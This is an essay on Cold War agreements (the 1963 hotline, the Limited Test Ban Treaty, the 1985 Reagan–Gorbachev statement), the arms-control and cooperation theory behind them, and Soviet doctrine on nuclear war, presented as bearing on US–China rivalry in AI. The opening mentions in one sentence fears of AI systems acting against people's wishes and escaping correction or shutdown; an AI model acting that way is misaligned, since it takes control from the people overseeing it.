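# Cold War agreements based on a shared interest in survival, and what they imply for advanced AI

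## The rivalry, the weapons and the agreements

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, that ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The two governments were ideological rivals, and the official doctrine of each held that the other's social system was wrong and expected or sought its end. Each also came to have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Between 1963 and 1985 they nevertheless reached several agreements that both presented as serving a common interest in avoiding nuclear war. The best known are the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow; the Limited Test Ban Treaty (the test ban), under which the parties may test nuclear weapons only underground; and a joint statement by the American president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear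 war "cannot be won and must never be fought". These agreements also bear on artificial intelligence (AI). The leading powers in AI, the United States and China, are rivals too, and many researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

### What each side believed about the other

*United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950), which Teaching American History publishes in abridged form, became the foundation of American national security policy when President Harry Truman signed it that September. Its main author, the State Department planner Paul Nitze, described the Soviet Union as driven by "a new fanatic faith" and seeking absolute authority over the rest of the world. The American aim was to "hasten the decay of the Soviet system" by means short of war. Nitze thought that even a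 military victory would settle little, because the conflict was one of ideas and totalitarian forces would soon revive. Reagan kept the aim. In *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (White House, 1983), a secret directive of that January, he told officials to resist Soviet expansion, promote what change they could inside the Soviet Union, and negotiate on terms of strict reciprocity. Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, attended the 1985 meeting with Gorbachev, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1985).

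Soviet leaders were just as confident of the opposite outcome. In *On peaceful coexistence* (1959), an article for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Nikita Khrushchev, then First Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, wrote that communism would supersede capitalism as inevitably as capitalism had replaced feudalism. *On peaceful coexistence* explained a doctrine he had restated at the party's 1956 congress, that states with opposed systems can avoid war while the ideological struggle goes on. On this view, communism would prevail without Moscow exporting revolution. Moscow also had to avoid a war over the matter, since there were "only two ways: peaceful coexistence or the most destructive war in history". American intelligence officers did not take this at face value. One officer's covering note to the CIA's *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959) called the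 article an almost classic example of a "double track" approach, because Khrushchev had left out the communist movement's subversive work abroad.

Khrushchev compared the two countries to neighbours who need not like each other but both intend to stay where they are. President John F. Kennedy made a similar comparison in the June speech that reopened talks on the test ban. He said that Americans found communism "profoundly repugnant", but that peace did not require people to love their neighbours, only to live with them in mutual tolerance (Kennedy, 1963). Neither man asked the other to give up his beliefs first. The two countries were still rivals that summer, so an end to the rivalry cannot explain the agreements they reached.

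### The weapons

A fission bomb, like the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945, releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb uses a fission explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in August 1953. A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, given in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). In the Bravo test of March 1954, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, the United States exploded a device that it expected to yield eight megatons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, it yielded about 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

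Bravo also made the public familiar with the word fallout, meaning radioactive debris that an explosion lifts into the air and that wind and rain bring down elsewhere. The debris spread well beyond the zone the planners had marked out and gave radiation sickness to nearby islanders and to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a 2001 study by American health agencies that tentatively attributed more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States to the decade's fallout.

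A survival interest is a government's interest in avoiding an outcome that would destroy its own country, whatever else it values. A full-scale exchange of hydrogen bombs would be such an outcome. Fallout from nuclear tests was a grave harm, but a country could survive it, so the test ban is a less obvious case of shared survival interest than its reputation suggests.

Both governments relied on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose more than it could gain. Reagan's directive called for forces that would leave Soviet leaders no incentive to start a war, however they calculated its result. By the 1960s both sides faced the threat of retaliation. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reports that Kennedy had realised by the time of the test ban that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from a Soviet response.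 Khrushchev had written in 1959 that in a world war no country could "shut itself off from a crushing blow". Deterrence needs no treaty or trust, so in principle it could have kept the peace on its own. But it is bad at preventing a war that nobody intends, which might start with an accident or a misread signal, so rivals can gain from talking about that risk.

Such cooperation is usually called arms control, which means any cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Arms control need not reduce weapons; the hotline, for example, removed none. Most of it depends on verification, the means by which one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. Problems with verification delayed the test ban for years, because instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The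 rival states also had unofficial diplomacy, or Track II, in which their private citizens or scientists held talks, often with their governments' knowledge. Scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, prominent citizens at the Dartmouth Conferences, and clergy through their churches.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The two countries came closest to nuclear war in October 1962. The State Department's Office of the Historian summarizes the crisis in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. Khrushchev had secretly agreed with the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, to put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American invasion. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. On 27 October a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba,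 and Kennedy's advisers prepared to attack within days. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had promised not to attack Cuba, and his brother Robert had secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. Throughout the crisis, each side struggled to read the other's intentions, and messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

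### The agreements

Eight months later the two governments signed the hotline memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces its text (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963), the State Department reproduces the treaty, and the Reagan Library reproduces the 1985 statement.

| Agreement | Date | Parties | What it bound them to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Signed and in force 20 June 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Set up the link, keep it working continuously, and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Yes, from signature |
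| Test ban | Signed 5 August 1963, in force 10 October 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom; open to all other states | Carry out no nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, nor any underground that spreads radioactive debris abroad; give no help to others who do | Yes, but a party may leave on three months' notice if events jeopardise its "supreme interests" |
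| Reagan–Gorbachev statement | 21 November 1985 | United States, Soviet Union | Politically, to prevent any war between them, not to seek military superiority, and to speed up arms talks | No |

The hotline memorandum was a binding agreement that took effect at once, and the State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963) appeared in the official American series of treaties and other international acts. An American president can make such an agreement without a Senate vote. The test ban treaty needed one, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement has no clause on entry into force or withdrawal. The United Nations circulated it as a General Assembly document at the request of both countries' ambassadors, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020), but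 this publicized the statement without giving it legal force.

The agreements also differed in how much they demanded of each side. The hotline required some teleprinters and cable, and the memorandum does not oblige either leader to send a message. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the link carried only text, with no red telephone, so that leaders would have time to read before they answered. The test ban ruled out the cheaper way of testing but still allowed underground tests. The 1985 statement required nothing immediately, although its promise about military superiority would have been hard to keep.

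### What would count as an explanation

In public, leaders often gave shared survival as the reason for these agreements. Kennedy (1963), on the day the hotline agreement was signed in Geneva, presented it as a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". After the 1985 summit, the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, declared that mankind faced a choice "between survival and the threat of destruction" (translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library). The test ban is an exception, as its preamble refers to ending the arms race and the contamination of the environment but does not mention survival.

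However, the reasons leaders gave in public may not have been their real ones. If survival motivated these leaders, the records should show them giving that reason privately to their own advisers, where they had little to gain from sounding noble. They should also have given up something they would otherwise have kept, such as a weapon, a series of tests or some political support. An agreement that required neither side to give anything up is compatible with an interest in survival but is little evidence of one.

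Four other explanations compete with this one, and the most developed is that the superpowers wanted an advantage over third parties. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape arms control theory, complained in 1985 that the talks had gone wrong by counting weapons and ignoring the accuracy and speed that might make a first strike tempting. Cameron reasons that this was a strange result if the aim had been to remove that temptation. He argues that the superpowers were mostly containing threats to their joint dominance, above all the prospect of a West German or a Chinese bomb. But he also holds that they feared such bombs because more nuclear states meant more ways for a war to start, so his account ties the survival interest to an interest in staying dominant. Kennedy's advisers likewise expected a Chinese bomb both to endanger American security and to reduce American influence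 in Asia. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the two governments still wanted an agreement once it was clear that the third party would not join.

Propaganda is a simpler motive, and there is good private evidence for it. In May 1954 Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, told his National Security Council that a pause in testing could put the Russians "on the spot", at a time when everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (quoted in Burr and Montford). But he was also personally interested in halting the tests, so the remark does not show that he cared only about image.

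Both governments took money into account. Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that the Soviet Union had cut its forces by more than two million men and spent the savings on the economy, while Reagan's directive warned officials against easing the burden of Soviet choices about resources. But saving money seems a weak explanation for these agreements, because the teleprinter link saved nothing and the test ban pushed testing underground, where it cost more. It is a more plausible motive for the 1985 statement, in which the leaders endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms.

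Kennedy faced domestic pressure in both directions. Public alarm about fallout and Democratic senators such as Hubert Humphrey pushed him towards a ban, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories pushed him to keep testing. Khrushchev's military also wanted to test. A leader can sign an agreement for several of these motives at once, and records seldom show directly whether the agreement would have happened without the survival motive.

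### The evidence and its weaknesses

Governments write public texts to make themselves look good. According to the National Security Archive (2005), once the two leaders were home from the Geneva summit, Gorbachev emphasised the sentence about nuclear war and played down the sharp quarrel over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Reagan presented the meeting as a victory in which he had kept that plan and pressed Gorbachev on human rights.

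Memoirs are written later, by people with reputations to protect, so they call for caution, as do claims by participants in unofficial diplomacy about what their own meetings achieved. Embarrassing admissions deserve more trust. Khrushchev, for example, wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which fits his refusal to let many of them in.

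Records of private conversations are the best evidence. Kennedy taped many of his meetings, and the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* opens with the thirteen days in which he and a small circle of advisers dealt with the missiles in Cuba. However, Kennedy knew he was being recorded, and most of the others did not. For the Reagan years, the Office of the Historian's *Sources* lists minutes of the National Security Council and a smaller planning group among the papers used for its volume on 1983 to 1985.

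There is much less evidence from the Soviet side. Russian archives have opened only part of the Politburo's and the military's files, and all sixty-five documents in Burr and Montford's collection come from the American government. Much of what they contain about Soviet motives is therefore an American's interpretation of a Soviet official. W. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the test ban for Kennedy in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate China. He may well have been right, but his belief is only indirect evidence of what Khrushchev wanted.

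## Theory: why enemies can agree not to be destroyed

Around 1960 a group of American scholars began to argue that a country could make itself safer by cooperating with the enemy it was preparing to fight. The best-known statement of the idea is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They thought the likelihood of war depended largely on military technology and on what each side expected of the other. They wrote that "we and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*).

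Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, had already considered how to remove the incentive to strike first. If each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, a surprise attack could destroy them. After a false alarm, each government must launch its bombers quickly or risk losing them, and knowing that the other faces the same choice gives it another reason to hurry. War could follow even though both governments would have preferred peace. If enough of each side's forces would survive an attack to strike back, neither needs to hurry, so each side is safer when the other's weapons are secure. Schelling compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages. He drew the odd conclusion that weapons able to destroy cities, but not the enemy's missiles, may be more stabilizing because they give neither side a reason to strike first.

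Schelling saw such measures as part of a national military policy and hoped the armed services might come to support them. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), he described war and the preparations for it as non-zero-sum, meaning that both sides can lose at once.

### Agreeing on the worst outcome

Suppose that an American and a Soviet leader each rank four possible futures: their own system prevails, the rivalry goes on, the other system prevails, or a nuclear war destroys both countries. Each wants a victory that the other dreads. But if both rank nuclear war below continued rivalry, both gain from an agreement that makes war less likely without settling who prevails. Even a leader who would rather see the country destroyed than living under the other system can sign, because the agreement continues the rivalry and does not concede defeat. Such a leader has reason to refuse only if signing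 would make defeat more likely.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Two governments are in harmony when the policies each pursues for its own reasons already suit the other, so they have nothing to negotiate. They cooperate when their policies conflict and they adjust them, so we should expect cooperation between governments that disagree.

Some agreements need much more policing than others. Arthur Stein, in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), explained this by distinguishing common interests from common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, both governments prefer a certain outcome to the one they will reach on their own, but each does better by cheating on it. The standard model is the prisoners' dilemma. For example, two governments might both prefer that neither builds a new missile than that both do, but each would most like to be the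 only one with the missile and least like to be the only one without it. Each then does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement can prevent this only if it defines cheating and lets each side detect it. Stein gave the SALT agreements, which limited the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces in the 1970s, as an example.

In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties may want different outcomes, but there is at least one they all want to avoid. Stein's example is two cars that reach an intersection at the same time. Each driver wants to go first, but neither wants a collision. Any rule that both drivers know will work, such as letting the car on the right go first. Nobody has to police the rule, because a driver who breaks it puts their own car at risk. Stein called such arrangements self-enforcing. Another is the use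 of English between pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language.

Nuclear war is an obvious common aversion, but an agreement that reduces the risk of it can still reward cheating. The hotline resembles a traffic rule at an intersection, since a government that let its end of the link fail would mostly hurt itself. The test ban is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, because both governments might want fewer tests while each could gain from testing in secret. Arguments over verification delayed the test ban for years but did not delay the hotline, which fits this distinction.

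One side can also exploit a shared aversion. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Both fear a crash most, so a driver who convincingly refuses to swerve will win. In July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any nuclear strikes should serve "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", raising the risk until Moscow backed down. Paul Nitze later called this a mug's game, because if the Americans used three weapons the Soviets might use six, and eventually somebody would decide to strike first with everything. Gavin finds the memo hard to reconcile with *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling was writing at about the same time. I think anyone who relies on the common-aversion argument has to accept that fear of war gives leaders a means of blackmail as well as a reason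 to cooperate. They are more likely to cooperate once they doubt that they can win a contest of nerves, and Cameron reports that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had exhausted itself.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unrestrained arms race carries a 2% risk of nuclear war each year and that mutual restraint would cut this to 1%. Over 20 years, the risk of war would be about 33% (1 − 0.98^20) in the race and about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) under restraint, a reduction of 15 percentage points.

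A cautious leadership values survival at 1 and nuclear war at 0. If restraint lowers the probability of war by 0.15, it is worth 0.15 to this leadership, whatever its ideology. A confident leadership expects its cause to win the war and values that outcome at 0.9. It considers war only 0.1 worse than survival, so the same restraint is worth 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015. Suppose restraint also weakens the signatory slightly relative to its rival, and either leadership would count this as a loss of 0.05.

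| Leadership | Value it puts on nuclear war | Years it looks ahead | Gain from restraint | Gain after the loss of 0.05 | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Confident | 0.9 | 20 | 0.015 | −0.035 | No |
| Cautious but short-sighted | 0 | 5 | 0.047 | −0.003 | No |

With these numbers, a leadership that looks 20 years ahead will sign as long as it values the war at less than about two-thirds. So leaders can be fairly optimistic about surviving a nuclear war and still want restraint, unless they think the war would be nearly as good as peace. Some Soviet leaders denied that such a war would end civilization, and Mao Zedong made light of the damage it would do, so it matters a great deal whether they believed what they said.

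The short-sighted leadership fears war as much as the cautious one, but it refuses the agreement because it would lose position immediately, while most of the reduction in risk would come further in the future than it considers.

Real leaders had no such numbers. Two governments can agree that nuclear war would be the worst outcome and still disagree about whether a particular treaty makes it less likely. Opponents of the test ban in Washington could say without contradiction that they feared war as much as Kennedy did but thought continued testing was the better way to prevent it.

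### Relative gains and repeated play

Realists explain world politics through competition for power among states with no authority above them. The most influential of them, Kenneth Waltz, assumed that the primary motive of states is to survive, as John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*. The survival argument starts from much the same assumption, but Waltz drew a less hopeful conclusion. States that fear for their survival will want to be somewhat more powerful than their likely rivals, so they will consider who gains more from any agreement.

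In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) used this point against Stein, Keohane and others, who he thought had misunderstood the realists. They had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, but a state may refuse a deal even when nobody will cheat, because its rival would gain more. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with an agreement as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. In the worked example, if the cautious leadership gains 0.15, its rival gains 0.20 and k is 1, the gap reduces the leadership's satisfaction by 0.05.

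Stein accepted that two governments have nothing "in common" if they care only about the difference between their gains. But such a government would have to regard the destruction of both countries as no worse than the prosperity of both, since the difference is zero either way. Few leaders can have believed this, and Waltz's theory does not require it, because states in his account want power for the sake of survival. The strength of the realist objection therefore depends on the size of the risk of destruction and the size of the relative loss. Accepting a large risk to avoid a small loss would be foolish, but accepting a small risk might be sensible if it avoided a large loss that could leave the country open to conquest later.

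In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals, but much less if their situation was not a prisoners' dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Grieco challenged the assumptions behind this, and in the exchange that followed (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Snidal offered a further proof that more competitors weaken the effect. The Cold War was the hard case because it had two main rivals, but avoiding war was partly a problem of common aversion, which made cooperation easier.

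The usual answer to the fear of cheating is that rivals meet again. Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), ran computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoners' dilemma against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. In Axelrod's scoring, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. Against a player who never cooperates again after one betrayal, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − w) points, and cheating from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good whenever w is one half or more. Players can therefore cooperate without a referee, provided that they expect to go on meeting and can see what the other has done.

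Keohane applied this reasoning to governments, which deal with each other for decades on many subjects. He argued that international institutions help by making it easier to find out who has kept a promise. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise held that states can realize common interests through negotiation or tacit cooperation, even with no sovereign to enforce the terms.

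Stein doubted that repetition would often be enough in international politics, because the game has to go on indefinitely and states can disappear. He also thought the stakes were so high that, without an agreement, fear of exploitation would lead states to cheat first. He is surely right about a successful first strike, which would leave nobody to retaliate in the next round. He is less persuasive about a secret nuclear test, because a single test seldom changes the balance of power and the other side could resume its own tests once it noticed. Repeated play can therefore support agreements in which one betrayal does limited harm, and governments can limit the harm by starting with small steps. It does not answer Grieco's objection, though, because a rival who keeps every promise may still gain more.

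### Modus vivendi and overlapping consensus

An agreement that serves two rivals when they sign it may later stop doing so. The philosopher John Rawls discussed such arrangements in *Political Liberalism* (1993), a book mainly about citizens of one country who hold different religions and philosophies. In a modus vivendi, each party keeps an arrangement because doing so currently serves its interests. Rawls compared this to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Both keep the treaty as long as breaking it would not benefit them, but each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. He thought that religious toleration began this way in sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, and that either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become dominant.

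In an overlapping consensus, people with different doctrines support the same principles, each for moral reasons within their own doctrine. They keep supporting the principles even if their own group becomes strong enough to do without them. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus as people came to value an arrangement they had first accepted reluctantly.

The Cold War agreements look like a modus vivendi, and the test ban's withdrawal clause explicitly allows for a change in circumstances. But the balance behind them was unusual, because an interest in survival does not depend on equal forces. One side could have more missiles and still have the same reason to avoid war, as long as the other could retaliate. It would lose that reason only if it could attack safely, for example with a defence that could stop the retaliation.

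The superpowers may also have shared an overlapping consensus on one point, that nuclear war must not happen. Khrushchev defended coexistence in communist terms and Kennedy in terms of tolerance. To know whether either man held coexistence as a principle, one would need to see how his government acted when it no longer needed the other's restraint, and the Cold War offers few such cases.

### Five conditions

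These arguments yield five conditions under which ideological rivals should be able to reach and keep an agreement. The motive comes from shared peril, meaning that each leadership believes the catastrophe would hit it too. This condition follows from the common-aversion argument and from the contrast between the cautious and the confident leadership. If shared peril matters, governments should become more interested in agreement after a frightening crisis, and leaders who expect to survive or win a nuclear war should turn down terms that others accept. The other four conditions concern whether rivals who want an agreement can reach and keep one.

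Balanced effect means that the agreement changes the rivals' relative strength very little. Grieco's objection and Rawls's modus vivendi both lead to it. One would expect rivals to agree most easily on things that give neither an advantage, a state that is behind to reject an agreement that would keep it there, and agreements to come under strain when the balance shifts. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organization CNA, McDonnell (2023) concluded from three early Cold War negotiations that cooperation usually preserves the existing balance of advantage.

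Cooperation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma depends on detecting cheating, since nobody can retaliate against a betrayal they have not noticed. In the worked example, suppose that a balanced agreement is worth 0.15 to the cautious leadership if both sides keep it, and that an undetected cheat would cost it 0.2. It should sign if it puts the chance of such cheating below about 43%. The confident leadership, which gains only 0.015 and risks the same loss, should sign only if it puts the chance below about 7%. So the leaders who fear war least should demand the strictest verification. Self-enforcing agreements, like the hotline, should need hardly any.

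Verification can upset the balance. McDonnell advises officials to seek inspections invasive enough to detect cheating in time, but not so invasive that they become a way to gather intelligence. A country that relies on secrecy to hide its weakness will find it hard to meet both conditions.

An agreement is also easier to reach when it needs fewer parties. If each necessary state independently has a 90% chance of joining and complying, an agreement between two states succeeds 81% of the time and one among ten succeeds about 35% of the time. Oye included the number of players among the main influences on cooperation, and McDonnell recommends keeping it small. The relevant number here is how many states must join before the agreement is worth having, so this is compatible with Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less when there are more competitors. Two superpowers can gain from a hotline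 even if nobody else has one. They gain much less from limits on a weapon that a third country keeps developing, so that country's refusal to join should make them hesitate.

Finally, the agreement needs leaders who can commit, meaning leaders who take a long view and have approval at home. The short-sighted leadership in the example refused a deal that it would have accepted with a longer horizon, and Axelrod's players cooperate only if they value the future enough. Approval at home matters because states outlast their leaders. If there is a 5% chance each year that domestic opponents will overturn an agreement, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, so a rival will value it less. One would expect insecure leaders to avoid agreements, or to use negotiations to score points. McDonnell found that the temptation to publicly blame an opponent for failure had often derailed attempts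 at cooperation.

McDonnell's explanation has three factors: relative advantage, time horizons and whether cheating is hard to conceal. These closely match three of the five conditions, which gives those three some support, although he reviewed the same theoretical literature before choosing his cases. A fair test has to include negotiations that failed.

### Whether leaders reasoned this way

The theorists showed that rivals could have reason to agree, but not that Kennedy or Khrushchev agreed for those reasons. The theorists did have access to American officials. Gavin reports that many members of the incoming Kennedy administration received *Strategy and Arms Control* within weeks of the inauguration. But Schelling's memo on Berlin also reached Kennedy, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it had made a "deep impression" on the president, so Kennedy could have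 learned from Schelling either to reduce the risk of war or to exploit it.

Theorists had to guess at Soviet thinking. In August 1961, Ithiel de Sola Pool observed in *On Escalation and Deterrence* that discussions of arms control "often assumed" a common interest in stability, because the weapons were so destructive. The assumption was reasonable, but theorists inferred it from the weapons, not from anything Soviet leaders had revealed about their own calculations.

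The worked example has the same weakness. After the fact, we can choose numbers to fit any decision, supposing that a government valued nuclear war at 0 if it signed and at 0.9 if it refused. The numbers help explain the decision only if there is separate evidence for them, such as what leaders told their own parties about nuclear war before they had a treaty to defend.

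## Soviet party documents on nuclear war and coexistence

Soviet leaders of Stalin's time held that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed, and that a new world war would destroy capitalism while socialism survived. A government that expects war can still dread it, so the first belief is compatible with a shared interest in survival. The second leaves very little room for one. A leadership that believes it will win resembles the confident leadership in the worked example, which valued nuclear war almost as highly as peace and refused the agreement. In 1956 the party gave up the claim that war was inevitable, but by 1963 its leaders had still not entirely given up the claim that socialism would win.

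### The doctrine Stalin left

Lenin had taught that capitalism, once it reached the stage of monopolies and empires, drove the great powers to fight over markets and colonies. Stalin (1946) applied this to the Second World War in *Stalin Election Speech*, calling the war the inevitable result of monopoly capitalism. By 1952 some party members thought the thesis was out of date. They argued that the United States now controlled the other capitalist countries too firmly to let them fight, and that powerful popular movements were defending peace. Stalin replied in *Economic Problems of the USSR* that Germany and Japan would rise again and that Britain and France would break with Washington for the sake of profits. He thought a peace movement might prevent or delay a particular war, but that war would remain inevitable until imperialism was abolished.

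Stalin expected these wars to be between capitalist countries. He reasoned that capitalists would be slower to attack the Soviet Union, because a war among themselves decided only which of them would dominate the others, whereas a war with a socialist state put capitalism itself at risk. He wrote this three years after the first Soviet atomic test, and the chapter does not mention nuclear weapons.

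According to Time's *Number 2 1/2*, Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister for most of the 1940s, promised in the 1950 election campaign that a new world war would "sweep away imperialism from the world". He also accused the West of blackmail with a hydrogen bomb that he said, correctly at the time, did not exist.

### The physicists' article

After Stalin died in March 1953, three men came to dominate the Soviet leadership: Georgy Malenkov, the head of government; Khrushchev, who ran the party; and Molotov, who was foreign minister again. In the spring of 1954, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, four leading scientists of the nuclear project drafted an article about what such weapons would do. Igor Kurchatov had directed the project's science since 1943, Abram Alikhanov had directed the building of its first heavy-water reactor, Isaak Kikoin ran uranium isotope separation,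 and A. P. Vinogradov was scientific director at the plant that turned plutonium into metal for weapons. The draft survives in the party's archive, and the nuclear researcher Yuri Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe it in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994).

The physicists wrote that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs and that their mass use would devastate the warring countries. Wind and rain would then spread radioactive debris over much of the Earth. They thought the world's stockpiles would be large enough within a few years to make life impossible everywhere, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would be enough to do this. By their own figures, one bomb would destroy all buildings within 10 to 15 kilometres, so a hundred would flatten at most about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland.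 Their claim about all life on Earth therefore depended on fallout. Later knowledge of fallout does not support a number that low, but this was the estimate the country's best-informed scientists gave its rulers.

The minister in charge of the nuclear programme, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the draft to Khrushchev on 1 April 1954, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and had no connection with weapons. The draft was not published, and Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it.

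The leadership found part of the article more useful. The article, "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal", was presented as a rebuttal of "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international pool for peaceful uses. The physicists objected that nuclear power stations also make plutonium, so the plan would spread the means of making bombs. Molotov used their objections that spring when he formally rejected the plan. The Soviet government held back their case against nuclear war, from which they had concluded that all military use of atomic energy should end.

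### Malenkov's speech

Malenkov had already said something similar in public, in a speech to Moscow voters on 12 March 1954 before an election to the Supreme Soviet. The speech, which newspapers printed the next day, is mostly about consumer goods, farming and labour productivity. On foreign affairs, Malenkov (1954), in *Речь товарища Г. М. Маленкова* ("Speech of Comrade G. M. Malenkov"), denied that mankind had to choose between a new world slaughter and the cold war. He said his government opposed the cold war because it was a preparation for a new world slaughter, which with modern weapons "means the death of world civilization". His rivals later used that phrase against him, though it was only half a sentence in an attack on Western policy. In the same speech he promised to keep the armed forces strong enough to stop any aggressor.

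Malenkov's speech still surprised people. Time's *Facing the Facts* pointed out that Soviet leaders, including Malenkov, had told Russians for years that a new war would destroy only the capitalist system. The same day, Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader, gave voters the usual line that Soviet hydrogen bombs deterred aggressors.

Malenkov cannot have taken the phrase from the finished article, because it mentions two American hydrogen explosions that spring, and the second took place on 27 March, after his speech. Smirnov and Zubok think that Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told him the substance earlier, but this is a guess, and he had other sources. News that the Bravo test had forced unplanned evacuations broke the day before he spoke, and Eisenhower had warned about nuclear weapons in December.

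Malenkov soon abandoned this position. Khrushchev and Molotov criticised him sharply at a meeting of the Central Committee, the party's governing body between congresses, and in April he declared that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack with the same weapons and that capitalism would collapse as a result.

### The meeting of January 1955

The Central Committee met again on 31 January 1955 to remove Malenkov as head of government. In the translated transcript, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), the remark about civilization is one of several charges. Khrushchev accused Malenkov of siding with the police chief Lavrenti Beria, whom the leadership had since executed, in a plan to give up socialism in East Germany, and of courting popularity by promising consumer goods. He said he had feared that Malenkov would become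 frightened and surrender if Winston Churchill came to Moscow for talks. Khrushchev also called the idea of the end of civilization theoretically incorrect and complained that comrades had mistaken it for party policy after foreigners quoted it.

Molotov went further and gave reasons. He said that communists exist to overthrow capitalism, that Marx had predicted their success more than a century earlier, and that they now had the Soviet Union and its allies behind them. If they convinced themselves that a war would end civilization along with capitalism, he said to laughter, they would have their heads on the wrong end of their bodies. He concluded that "no science, no political considerations" could justify Malenkov's statement. In another passage, which Smirnov and Zubok quote, he asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone must die in a war, and suggested that it would be better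 to supply everyone with coffins now.

Molotov argued from doctrine and did not discuss yields or fallout, although Malyshev had sent him the physicists' draft ten months earlier. He reasoned that if communism was bound to win, a war that left nobody to win it could not happen, so anyone who predicted such a war had made a theoretical error. Leaders who reason this way cannot learn from their own scientists that they face the same danger as their enemy.

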